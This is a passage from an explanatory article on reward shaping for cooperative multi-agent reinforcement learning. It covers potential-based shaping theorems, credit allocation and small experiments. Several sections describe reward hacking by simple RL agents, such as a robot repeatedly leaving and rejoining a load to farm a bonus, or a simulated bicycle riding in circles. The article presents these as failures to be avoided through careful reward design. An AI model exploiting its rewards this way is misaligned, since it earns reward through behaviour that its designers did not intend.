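# Encoding domain knowledge through reward shaping for cooperating reinforcement learning agents

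## Why teams of learning agents are given extra rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward for its actions and, over many attempts, learns to favour those that bring more reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at the same time to do one job together, such as moving goods in a warehouse or winning a simulated battle. The reward that matters to the designer often comes only when the team has finished the whole job, and a team trained on this reward alone may learn slowly or not at all. Designers therefore use what they know about the job to add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

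In a small example, two robots on a warehouse floor divided into cells must lift a load that is too heavy for one of them. On each step, each robot either moves one cell up, down, left or right, or grips. If they grip opposite ends of the load on the same step, the load rises, the team receives a reward of 1 and the attempt ends. The reward is 0 on all other steps.

### Agents, policies and games

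Each robot is an agent. The state *s* consists of the positions of the robots and the load in the warehouse at one moment. An observation is the part of the state that one robot's sensors detect, such as the cells around it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

The learning algorithm looks for policies with a high return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward *k* steps later is multiplied by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a lift after 10 steps is worth about 0.90 at the start of the episode and a lift after 50 steps about 0.61, so the quicker lift gives a higher return. Designers judge the finished policies by the task return, which is the plain sum of the rewards for what the designer actually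 wants (here the lift). It leaves out any other rewards the robots trained on.

The standard model of several agents acting in one world is the stochastic game, or Markov game. It has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a discount factor, and a reward function for each agent. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, write agent *i*'s reward as Rᵢ(s, **a**, s′), where s is the current state, **a** is the joint action of all the agents, and s′ is the next state. This definition does not require the agents to cooperate. The game is fully cooperative when all of them share one reward function, which is how *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a cooperative Markov game.

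The warehouse robots share their reward, but each sees only part of the floor. The model for this case is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The definition that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives has nine parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | two robots |
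| S | the states, with probabilities for the first one | every placing of robots and load |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent *i* | four moves and a grip |
| T(s, **a**, s′) | probability that joint action **a** leads from s to s′ | whether a wheel slips |
| R(s, **a**) | one reward for the whole team | 1 for a lift, otherwise 0 |
| Ωᵢ | the observations open to agent *i* | possible contents of the nearby cells |
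| O(**a**, s′, **o**) | probability of the joint observation **o** after **a** leads to s′ | how reliable the sensors are |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | at most 100 |
| γ | the discount factor | 0.99 |

A solution is a joint policy, one policy for each agent, and the best has the highest expected return. Checking every joint policy is impractical even in very small problems. Suppose each robot could make only two observations ("load in view" and "load not in view") and the episode lasted three steps. By Amato's counting formula, each robot would have 5⁷ = 78,125 deterministic policies, and the pair would have about 6.1 billion joint policies. Learning algorithms instead sample episodes and depend on the rewards in them to guide their search.

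### Three difficulties with rewards that come only at the end

A sparse reward is zero on almost every step and nonzero only when the agents complete the task or a major part of it. Such rewards are often easy to specify, as Abboud and Gal observe, but they give a learner little guidance. This problem is worse for teams than for single agents.

One reason is that success requires several agents to act well at once. If a wandering robot grips its end of a load on one step in a hundred, two robots wandering independently do so together on about one step in ten thousand. In a similar task from *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023), two agents on a 16 by 16 grid must grasp an item from its left and right sides and carry it to a drop zone, the only place where they earn a positive reward. The item moves only if both choose the same direction. With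 five options each, agents that act at random choose the same option on 20% of steps, and they often need thousands of steps before they see any reward. In a benchmark from *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), rovers must observe points of interest together, and coordination becomes more difficult as the number of rovers required at each point, called the "coupling factor", rises.

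Knowing which parts of a problem are separate can make the search much shorter. Two agents with *l* actions each have *l*² joint actions. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a game whose reward depends on only one agent's action. Trying each agent's actions separately finds the best reward within 2*l* attempts, while searching through the joint actions can take *l*² − *l* + 1. With ten actions each, that is 20 attempts compared with 91. The two robots can use this shortcut when walking to the load, since each can learn its own route, but not when lifting it, since the lift depends on both.

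The second difficulty is that each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Amato explains this with independent Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the return of its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. If the teammates' policies were fixed, this would be an ordinary single-agent problem, but the teammates are also learning, so the problem keeps changing (it is "non-stationary") and the estimates may never settle. In the warehouse, the left robot may grip many times while its partner is still in another aisle, and so learn a low value for gripping just as the partner starts to turn up.

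This can happen even when rewards are frequent. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) tested nine algorithms on the "climbing game". In each of 25 rounds, two agents each pick one of three actions and receive a shared reward. The best pair of actions earns 11, but if one agent plays its part and the other makes a particular wrong choice, the team loses 30. A safer pair earns 7. If the partner still picks at random, either action in the best pair earns −6.3 on average, so an agent has good reason to drop it early. Four of the nine algorithms earned exactly 175, or 7 a round, in all five independent training runs. Abboud and Gal argue that sparse rewards are a much bigger problem in teams because agents adapt to each other in this way.

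Finally, a shared reward doesn't show which agent earned it. Suppose the left robot goes straight to the load and waits while the right one circles a shelf for forty steps before joining it. Both receive a reward of 1, so the learning algorithm reinforces the circling as well as the waiting. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent and which action produced a shared result. *Applications of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Future Internet* (2021) describes "lazy" agents that are rewarded for their teammates' work. Splitting the reward fairly would help, but *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the agents' contributions are usually unknown or hard to measure. The difference reward partly solves this by giving each agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent's contribution.

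### One piece of knowledge, written three ways

Reward shaping adds a term *F*, chosen by the designer, to the task reward *r*. The sum *r* + *F* is called the shaped reward. *F* is most often a weighted sum of features of the environment, according to *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026), and many multi-agent environments come with such a sum built in.

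Extra rewards can far outweigh the task reward. Bahrpeyma, Heik and Reichelt (2026), in *AssemblyGrid v1*, simulate a factory cell where robots form temporary groups to carry out operations on a product. The environment's own reward is 1 for each delivered product. For training, they add another 10 per delivery, 3 for each completed operation, 2 each time a group starts one, 0.1 for every step of progress, and some small penalties. A product that needs a single joint operation therefore earns the team roughly 16 points, only 1 of which is the task reward. They judge the trained robots mainly by the number of deliveries, a measure that excludes the extra points.

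The warehouse designer knows that the robots must be near the load together before they can lift it, a useful fact that the task reward omits. The designer can put this into *F* in several ways, with different consequences.

An event bonus is a fixed reward given each time a chosen event happens. Suppose a team of two robots earns 0.1 whenever the second robot joins the first at the load. This helps a lot early in training, because the robots meet at the load far more often than they lift it. But one robot can leave and return every two steps. Over an episode of 100 steps, that earns close to 5 before discounting, while lifting the load earns 1 and ends the episode. The best policy under the shaped reward is to keep leaving and returning, and to lift only at the end of the episode, although the designer wanted the load lifted as soon as possible. This is reward hacking, which means earning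 high reward through behaviour that the designer did not intend.

A distance term penalizes robots for being far from the load. Suppose the team loses 0.01 on each step for every cell between each robot and the load. The team then gains nothing by stepping back and forth. But the term does harm when the task requires a detour. If the load needs a strap from a rack twelve cells away, the robot that fetches it incurs a penalty of 1.44 on the round trip. This is more than the reward for the lift, so the team does better by standing at the load and doing nothing.

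A potential function Φ(s) gives each state a number for how promising it is, and the robots earn the discounted change in that number, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose Φ is −0.1 times the two robots' total distance from the load. A robot that steps one cell away from the load reduces the team's reward by 0.099. Stepping back earns 0.1 one step later, which is worth 0.099 after discounting. The round trip therefore earns nothing, and so does the longer trip for the strap. Rewards of this form have been proven to leave the best behaviour unchanged under certain conditions. The proofs do not cover event bonuses, and *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that practical shaping often consists of such bonuses, as in the built-in rewards of Overcooked, a cooking game used to test teamwork in research.

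Real designs mix these forms. Sayed, Burgard and Kaiser (2026), in *Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects*, train robots to place themselves under a load so that each carries an equal share. A robot outside the load's outline receives a small reward for moving closer, much as it would under potential-based shaping. Inside the outline it receives a flat 0.1 per step. A further reward of 5 requires every robot to be inside and the weight to be spread evenly enough. *TeamHOI* (2026), on simulated figures that carry a table together, ties reward to cooperation more strictly. The reward for bringing the table near its target is zero unless every figure has both hands on the table.

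### Who receives the extra reward

The designer must also decide which agents receive an intermediate reward, a choice known here as credit allocation. Each of the three forms can go to a robot for its own part or to both robots for what they do as a pair:

| Form | To each robot separately | To both robots |
|---|---|---|
| Event bonus | 0.1 when it reaches the load | 0.1 each when the second one arrives |
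| Distance term | −0.01 × its own distance, every step | −0.01 × the total distance, every step |
| Potential | change in −0.1 × its own distance | change in −0.1 × the total distance |

Giving each robot its own extra reward eases credit assignment, since a robot that circles a shelf gets no reward for its partner's movement. But it leaves out part of the domain knowledge, because a robot at the load gets its full extra reward even if its partner is stuck in another aisle. Once the robots' rewards differ, the problem also changes from a Dec-POMDP to a general stochastic game, where the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe dense individual rewards as the common remedy for sparse team rewards, but warn that they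 do not always promote teamwork and are sometimes counterproductive.

Whether the recipient matters at all depends on the learning algorithm. Three algorithms recur in this field:

- Independent PPO (IPPO) lets each agent improve its own policy from its own observations with proximal policy optimization, a single-agent method that limits how far the policy moves in one update.
- Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) does the same, but during training the critic, the network that estimates future return, has access to information about the whole team.
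- QMIX learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these values into one team value, in such a way that the agents' individually best actions also make up the best joint action.

QMIX fits its team value to a single team reward, so it trains on the same total whether the designer gives an extra 0.1 to the left robot or to the right one. IPPO estimates a separate return for each agent, and MAPPO can too, as it does with the critic that Sayed and colleagues use. For these learners, moving a reward from one robot to the other changes what each robot learns. Agents Lab's *EPyMARL 2.0*, which describes a software library for training such teams, lists IPPO and MAPPO as able to handle individual rewards and QMIX as limited to a common one. By default, the library adds all individual rewards together, so which robot receives a reward makes no difference to IPPO or MAPPO either unless the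 user changes that setting. One way around QMIX's limit appears in *The Emergence of Individuality* (2020), which adds individual rewards through an extra training signal on each agent's own value function.

Algorithms are harder to compare when the extra rewards are also allocated differently. Bahrpeyma and colleagues give a robot a reward of 0.05 for offering to join an operation. Under IPPO and MAPPO, that robot receives the whole amount. Under QMIX, they average it over the team, so on a grid of thirty robots one offer adds less than 0.002 to the common reward. In their easiest scenario with joint operations, IPPO and MAPPO succeeded in about three quarters of their resolved attempts to form a group, and QMIX in 1.5%. The reward for offering is small beside the other rewards and may have had little to do with this difference, but the algorithm and the allocation changed together, so their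 effects cannot be separated.

Algorithms also differ in how much they need extra rewards. Papoudakis and colleagues tested several with four robots in a small simulated warehouse where only completed deliveries earned a reward. MAPPO reached a return of 49.42 and IPPO 31.82, while QMIX reached 0.30. They gave QMIX a tenth as many training steps because it reuses stored experience, so the gap does not cleanly measure the difference between the algorithms. In their view, an agent's reward in this task is so rarely above zero that QMIX has almost nothing from which to learn individual values.

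### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Proofs can establish that a form of shaping preserves the best joint policies or the Nash equilibria in every game that meets their assumptions. They don't establish how fast a team learns or which of several equilibria it reaches. Small controlled experiments can measure learning speed because they hold the task and the algorithm fixed and vary only the knowledge in the reward or which agent receives it, but their tasks are often as simple as the two robots and the load. Benchmark comparisons cover harder tasks, but the environment's built-in rewards, the tuning and the choice of algorithm can also affect the score, as the factory example shows.

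A documented exploit proves that a particular reward can fail in a particular way, but a collection of exploits doesn't show how often rewards fail. In some experiments, a language model writes the reward function to test whether part of the designer's job can be automated. The results depend on how many candidate rewards the system tries and how it chooses among them. Reports from large training runs show what teams achieved with shaped rewards at full scale, but they cannot show how much the extra rewards contributed unless the developers also trained a comparable team without them.

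## What the proofs guarantee about shaped rewards in teams

The main theorem about reward shaping was a response to a failure. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal, but it rode in circles, collecting the progress reward again and again (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). A year later, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced several well-known failures of this kind to added rewards that are not differences in a potential function.

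### The theorem for one agent

The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, which is a stochastic game with a single agent. Adding F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward does not change which policies are optimal. This is true for any potential function Φ, even one that is a very poor guide to the task.

The reason is that the shaping rewards cancel over a loop. Suppose γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Moving from A to B gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × −10 = −9, and the lap adds 0 in total. By contrast, an event bonus of 10 for entering B adds 10 on the first lap, 8.1 on the next after discounting, and about 52.6 in total if the agent never stops. If finishing the task gave a reward of 50, the best policy under this bonus would be to circle forever.

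The same thing happens on longer paths. Each state's potential counts once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. Over T steps, only the ends remain:

Σ γᵏ[γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summed from k = 0 to T − 1.

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term on the right goes to zero as T grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy.

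An agent can receive shaping reward at every step of a loop without violating the theorem, a point Bahrpeyma makes against the common statement that a cycle generates no shaping reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in a state with potential −10 earns −9 + 10 = 1 on each step, for a discounted total of 10. If it moves at once to a state with potential 0 and stays there, it earns 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. The totals are equal, so staying in the first state brings no advantage.

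*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling by a positive factor may make a suboptimal policy look best.

### The argument for several agents

In a team, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so the theorem needs a different target. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, used the Nash equilibrium. Their argument has four steps:

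1. Shaping changes only the reward functions of the agents that receive it. States, actions and transition probabilities stay the same, so any joint policy still produces the same histories with the same probabilities.
2. Hold the policies of all agents except agent *i* fixed, and take one history that starts in s₀. Without shaping, agent *i*'s return is Uᵢ = Σ γʲrⱼ, where rⱼ is its reward on step *j*. With shaping, the return is Uᵢ − Φ(s₀), because the other potentials cancel.
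3. The amount Φ(s₀) does not depend on anything agent *i* does. If one of its policies earned at least as much as another before shaping, it still does, so its best responses to the other agents are unchanged.
4. A Nash equilibrium consists of best responses, and step 3 applies to each agent in turn. The shaped game therefore has the same Nash equilibria as the original, however many agents receive shaping.

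In the warehouse example, Φ is again −0.1 times the robots' total distance from the load. If that distance starts at 12 cells, then Φ(s₀) = −1.2, and every joint policy that ends in a lift earns exactly 1.2 more with shaping than without it.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result in a different way. They start with the value of each joint action at an equilibrium and subtract Φᵢ(s), agent *i*'s own potential, from all the values in state s, which doesn't change how the actions compare. They then show that the resulting values satisfy the equations that define an equilibrium in the shaped game.

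They also proved a converse, which Devlin and Kudenko had not. If an added reward is not potential-based, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibrium. Their example has three states. From the first, player 1 can go straight to the third or take a detour through the second, and the other players' actions make no difference. Suppose the task gives a reward of 5 for the direct route and nothing for the detour, and a designer adds a bonus of 10 for entering the second state. Without the bonus, the direct route is better by 5 to 0. With it, the detour is better by 10 to 5. The same construction works for any bonus that favours one route by some amount, because if the task gives the other route a reward of half that amount, the bonus reverses player 1's choice.

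Only potential-based shaping is safe in all games. Event bonuses of other forms may still be harmless, but a designer who uses one has to rely on facts about the particular game. The set of safe changes for a single known task is larger, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises it in full.

### Shaping as a set of starting values

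The simplest form of Q-learning keeps a table with one estimated return, or Q-value, for each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as writing the potentials into this table before training. The example with A and B shows how. Let both tables move halfway towards each new estimate (a learning rate of 0.5), and let the task reward be 0:

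| | Shaping, table starts at 0 | No shaping, table starts at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Start: value of "go" in A | 0 | 0 |
| Start: value of "back" in B | 0 | 10 |
| "Go" after moving A→B | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 0.5 × (0.9 × 10) = 4.5 |
| "Back" after moving B→A | 0.5 × (−10 + 0.9 × 4.5) = −2.975 | 10 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 4.5 − 10) = 7.025 |

The two entries for B differ by Φ(B) = 10 both before and after. Since the two entries for each action in a state differ by the same amount, a learner that picks the highest entry, with or without occasional random moves, behaves the same in both cases. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to teams by including every agent's action and reward in each recorded experience, so a shaped agent affects its teammates exactly as an agent with the equivalent starting table would.

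For tabular learners, a potential function amounts to a first guess at the values. Lu and colleagues note that the ideal guess is Φᵢ = Vᵢ*, the true value of each state at equilibrium. With that potential, an agent can determine an action's value from the reward on a single step. But the designer would need to know the transition probabilities and rewards to compute Vᵢ*, so in practice Φᵢ can only approximate it. A game with several equilibria can also have several versions of Vᵢ*, and a designer who approximates one of them favours that equilibrium.

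Even the ideal potential does not ensure fast learning. Under it, optimal actions have a shaped value of 0 and all others have negative values. If all table entries start at 0, a bad action looks as good as an optimal one until the learner tries it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) studied this on a 25 by 25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue for starting values slightly below those of the optimal actions, so that the value of the first optimal action the learner tries rises above the rest. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a similar finding that, with occasional random exploration, learning speed depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potentials.

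### Why the guarantee is weaker for a team

For a single tabular learner, a bad potential only slows learning. Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy under standard conditions, and all optimal policies have the same return. Nash equilibria, however, can have very different returns. In the climbing game described earlier, the pair of actions that earns 7 and the pair that earns 11 are both equilibria, since neither agent gains by switching alone.

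Suppose the warehouse has a second load further away, and each load needs both robots. Lifting the near load gives a return of 0.6, and lifting the far one gives 0.9. If both robots go to the same load, neither gains by going to the other one alone, so meeting at either load is an equilibrium. A potential based on distance to the near load raises the starting values around it and makes an early meeting there more likely. The robots may then settle on the near load and get a third less than the far load would have given them. The theorem still holds, because lifting the near load was already an equilibrium of the original game.

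Devlin and Kudenko attribute the effect to exploration. When shaping changes one agent's early actions, it changes what all the agents experience, and so which part of the game they explore together. They cite Wellman and Hu, who found that the joint policy reached by learning agents was highly sensitive to initial beliefs. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman used this influence to improve results, shaping one agent so that it led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward. In the coordination game that Devlin and Kudenko used to test their theorem, shaping both helped and hurt.

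The proof therefore guarantees that potential-based shaping cannot turn a joint policy into an equilibrium if it was not one already. Whether the team reaches an equilibrium, and which one, depends on the learning algorithm and the quality of the potential.

### One shared potential or one for each agent

If all agents share the task reward and the designer gives them all the same potential, the game stays fully cooperative. Every joint policy's return shifts by the same −Φ(s₀), so the team's best joint policy remains the best, as it would if one controller moved all the agents.

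If each agent has its own potential Φᵢ, the agents receive different rewards at each step, but they all rank joint policies in the same order as under the task reward, because agent *i*'s return is the team's return minus the constant Φᵢ(s₀). The ranking also stays the same if a library or algorithm adds the individual rewards together, because a sum of potential-based rewards with the same γ is also potential-based, with potential ΣΦᵢ. By contrast, an event bonus for one robot can give it a reason to act in ways that lower the team's return.

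The choice between separate and shared potentials does affect learning. If the left robot's potential rises towards the near load and the right robot's rises towards the far one, each potential is safe, but together they send the robots to different loads. Separate potentials can also encode a useful division of labour, such as one robot for each end of the load. With a shared potential based on total distance, the left robot receives about 0.1 whenever its partner steps closer, whatever its own action. These shaping rewards cancel over an episode but add noise to each update, which is one reason some designers build potentials from counterfactual estimates of each agent's contribution.

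### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to reduce the guidance as the team improves, or revise Φ using what the team has learned. According to Bahrpeyma, Devlin and Kudenko extended their result to this case in 2012. If Φₖ is the potential in force at step *k*, the added reward must be

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

A state's potential is then the same when an agent enters it as when the agent leaves, so the sum again reduces to −Φ₀(s₀). The potentials must be bounded, and in tasks that end, the final potential must not depend on the last action.

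The pairing is easy to get wrong. Suppose the designer halves the weight of the shaping after the first step of the loop between A and B. Multiplying the whole term by the current weight gives a reward of 9 for the move to B and 0.5 × −10 = −5 for the move back, or −4.5 after discounting, so the loop yields a net reward of 4.5. With the correct pairing, the move to B gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the move back again gives −4.5 after discounting, so the net reward is zero.

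When an algorithm stores past steps and trains on them again, a stored step may carry a shaping reward from an old potential. Updating only the arrival part of that reward breaks the cancellation. Updating both parts to the newest potential restores the cancellation for a fixed potential, but the target then moves each time the potential changes. Storing both original parts preserves the reward the agent received, but a training batch will mix rewards from many versions of Φ. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which option works best.

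The guarantee also depends on what causes Φ to change. If Φ follows a timetable fixed in advance, the designer can treat time as part of the state, and the guarantee carries over to the original task. If Φ depends on a running statistic such as visit counts, the state must include that statistic. The problem is harder when Φ depends on the learner's own value estimates or policy. An invariance result would then apply to the game and the learner as one combined system, and Bahrpeyma warns that such a result does not imply that shaping preserves the original task's optimal policies.

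When a team's shaping keeps changing, the meaningful guarantee is that the shaped game keeps the equilibria of the original game. This guarantee applies only if the shaping is added to the task reward. If a generated or learned reward replaces the task reward, there is no original game to compare with, so the theorem does not apply and the designer has to judge the policies by an independent measure.

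So far, shaping methods have tended to offer either flexibility or a proof, but not both. Six of the methods in Bahrpeyma's comparison add a shaping reward and adjust it according to measured task performance, so they can detect guidance that harms the task. None of the six has a proof of exact invariance. No theorem rules out having both, and Bahrpeyma selected papers by following citations, so the comparison may have missed a method that does.

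### Advice about actions

A potential over states cannot express "grip now" directly. In a one-shot version of the climbing game, it is no help at all, because all choices start in the same state and lead straight to the end, where the potential is zero. Potential-based advice lets the potential φ depend on the action as well. It comes in two forms:

- Look-ahead advice adds γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action.
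- Look-back advice adds φ(s, a) − γ⁻¹φ(s⁻, a⁻), where s⁻ and a⁻ are the previous state and action.

Look-ahead advice lowers the learned value of each action by φ(s, a), which varies between actions, so the algorithm has to add φ back when it chooses. Suppose gripping has a true value of 5 and waiting 4, and the designer favours gripping with φ = 3 for gripping and 0 for waiting. The learned values become 2 and 4, so an agent that simply picks the higher one will wait. Look-back advice doesn't need this correction, because from any step onwards its shaping rewards sum to −γ⁻¹φ(s⁻, a⁻), which is the same whichever action the agent now takes.

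Devlin and Kudenko expected such advice to preserve equilibria in teams but did not prove it. *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2021) adapted the advice to actor-critic learners, in which a critic's estimates guide updates to the policy, or actor. The method, SAM, gives each agent a potential, φ, that can depend on all the agents' observations and actions. A central critic uses this information in training, but each agent later acts on its own observations alone. With look-ahead advice, the actor's update adds φ to remove the distortion.

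The guarantee for SAM is narrower than the equilibrium theorem. It assumes that each agent's critic is a linear function of known features, that the actor learns more slowly than the critic, and that every agent has access to all the others' actions in training. Xiao and colleagues prove that the learning process then converges, and that at the end point

‖∇Jᵢ‖ ≤ Cᵢ · Eᵢ,

where Jᵢ is agent *i*'s return in the original game, Cᵢ limits how sharply its policy responds to its parameters, and Eᵢ limits (1 + γ) times the critic's error. If the critic is exact, the slope is zero, so a small adjustment to one agent's policy brings no first-order gain. A team stuck in a poor equilibrium can meet this condition too. With a poor critic, the bound allows a large slope, and the end point may not be even locally optimal.

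Xiao and colleagues tested SAM on three tasks with simulated particles, using MADDPG, a deep actor-critic algorithm. In one task, agents had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The potential rose as each agent approached a landmark the designer assigned to it, and one version also penalised moves in the wrong direction. That version had the highest average score over the last 1,000 training episodes in all three tasks. Agents trained on the sparse reward alone failed to cover the landmarks even partially.

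Much of the benefit in the landmark task probably came from assigning each agent a landmark. Three agents can divide three landmarks in six ways, and the potential fixes one of these assignments before training starts. Xiao and colleagues observe that agents without assigned landmarks may head for different ones at different times. The experiment shows that a potential can settle this choice for a team. It does not test invariance, because no group received the same knowledge in a form that was not potential-based.

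### Turning any reward into a potential

Designers often find it easier to write a reward such as "0.1 for reaching the load" than to invent a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method meant to accept any such reward. It learns a second value function from the designer's reward and uses that function as a changing potential. They claimed that this would leave the optimal policy unchanged.

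Bahrpeyma reports that Behboudian and colleagues disproved this claim in 2020 and 2022, showing by proof and experiment that the method can change the optimal policy. The correction that kept the optimal policy unchanged also removed much of the method's benefit in their tests. There is also a general reason to doubt that any such conversion could work. If it exactly reproduced a bonus of 10 for entering B, the agent would face the same rewards as under the plain bonus, and the optimal policy would change just as much. A conversion that preserves the optimal policy in every task must therefore give different rewards from the ones the designer wrote.

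Behboudian and colleagues' alternative uses the advice to influence the choice of actions, without changing the reward, and gradually reduces that influence to zero. Under their conditions, the agent converges to an optimal policy even if the advice is misleading. In 2021, Memarian and colleagues instead fit a dense reward to a ranking of past episodes by task return and gave conditions under which the optimal policy stays the same.

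### Conditions that practice breaks

The cancellation requires the γ in the shaping term to match the learner's discount factor. Rewarding plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), in effect sets the shaping γ to 1. If the learner's γ is 0.9, the trip from A to B and back then gives rewards of 10 and −10, but the second is discounted to −9, so each lap gains 1. The discounted total for endless laps is about 5.3. Raising the learner's γ to 0.99 reduces the gain per lap to 0.1, but later laps are discounted less, so the total is still about 5.

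When an episode ends, the potential of its final state must be zero. Suppose an agent in a state with potential 0 can end the episode either by finishing the task for a reward of 5 or by entering a dead end that gives no task reward but has potential 10. With γ = 0.9, the dead end gives a shaping reward of 9, and no later step takes it back. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that a nonzero final potential changes the solution the learner converges to. The rule also applies when the agent succeeds. If Φ rises to 10 just before the goal, the last step must add −10 in shaping, even if that looks odd to the designer. It applies to time limits too. If the warehouse episode stops after 100 steps with the robots 8 cells from the load in total, an uncorrected potential leaves a penalty of about 0.29 at γ = 0.99. The shaped reward then ranks failed attempts by where the robots stopped, which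 the task reward does not do.

The theorem still holds when agents use neural networks, because it describes the game rather than the learner. But it is much less reassuring for networks than for agents that store values in a table. Each update to a network changes its estimates for many states at once, so shaping is no longer equivalent to setting starting values, and the network may never find the optimum that the theorem preserves. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to Φ measurably affects deep learners, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy in an endless task. Bahrpeyma also cites a 2023 finding by Gupta and colleagues that potential-based shaping substantially impaired performance in some settings.

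Partial observation is the least settled case. Devlin and Kudenko argue that the same proof works for potentials over observations, though they add that a poor potential may prevent the agents from converging at all. Bahrpeyma holds that the standard arguments do not transfer directly. The cancellation does not depend on what the agents can see. If the training program computes Φ from the full state, the sum is still −Φ(s₀) for every joint policy, and the best joint policies stay the best. The link to starting values, however, no longer holds. The left robot may have the same view of its aisle whether its partner is two cells from the load or twenty, while the potential differs greatly. Its table has one entry for both situations, and the shaping rewards it receives there will vary for reasons it cannot observe.

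## Small experiments that vary only the designer's knowledge

Researchers have measured how fast shaped teams learn, and which equilibria they reach, in games and grid worlds small enough to analyse by hand.

### A coordination game with three equilibria

Devlin and Kudenko tested their theorem on a two-agent game based on one by Boutilier. Agent 1's first action decides where both agents go. One choice leads to a safe branch, where they earn 9 whatever they do next. The other leads to a risky state, where each agent picks *a* or *b*. They earn 10 if their picks match and lose 10 if they don't.

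The game has three Nash equilibria: taking the safe branch, matching on *a* and matching on *b*. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, since agent 1 would do better by switching to the safe branch. As in the climbing game, the best outcome is hard to learn, because the risky state is worth 0 on average while the partner still picks at random, and the safe branch is worth 9.

One team of Q-learners trained on the task reward alone. A second team also received shaping rewards from a good potential, which was 5 at the start, 10 in the risky state and 15 after a match. A third team had a bad potential, which was 15 after a mismatch instead of a match. Both potentials were 0 in all other states. Devlin and Kudenko trained each team 100 times, for 100,000 episodes each.

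The unshaped agents learned to match 72% of the time, the agents with the good potential 100%, and the agents with the bad potential 0%. The agents with the bad potential settled on the safe branch, which was already an equilibrium of the original game, rather than learning to mismatch. They settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for the unshaped agents, so quick convergence does not show that the designer's knowledge was good. The agents with the good potential needed only 2,000 episodes to become more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever were.

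A fourth team received an event bonus of 5 for entering the start state, 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for a mismatch. The table shows the total reward from one episode for each outcome. The totals for the potentials assume that any remaining potential is subtracted on the last move.

| Outcome | Task reward | With either potential | With the bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 5 | 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 |
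| Safe branch | 9 | 4 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Mismatch | −10 | −15 | 5 + 10 + 30 − 10 = 35 |

The bonuses make a mismatch the outcome with the highest total reward, and the fourth team learned to mismatch, losing 10 in task reward every episode. The two potentials, by contrast, give identical totals and differ only in when the rewards arrive. Under the bad potential, a match gives −10 at once and +10 a move later, while a mismatch gives +5 at once and −25 a move later. Agents that follow the early rewards will mismatch often, and agent 1 probably learns to avoid the risky state before the pair has learned to match there.

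The comparison between bonuses and potentials is not quite even, because the bonus for a mismatch was 30 and the bad potential for it was only 15. With a bonus of 15, a mismatch would total 20 and matching would still be best at 25. The bonus must exceed 20 for a mismatch to total more than matching.

### Positions and roles in simulated football

KeepAway is a training game from RoboCup, the robot football competition. Several keepers try to hold the ball in a small area against a team of takers with one fewer player. In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) trained the takers because they must all decide at the same moment whether to tackle for the ball or mark a keeper. Only one keeper has the ball at a time, so the keepers' side is closer to a single-agent problem.

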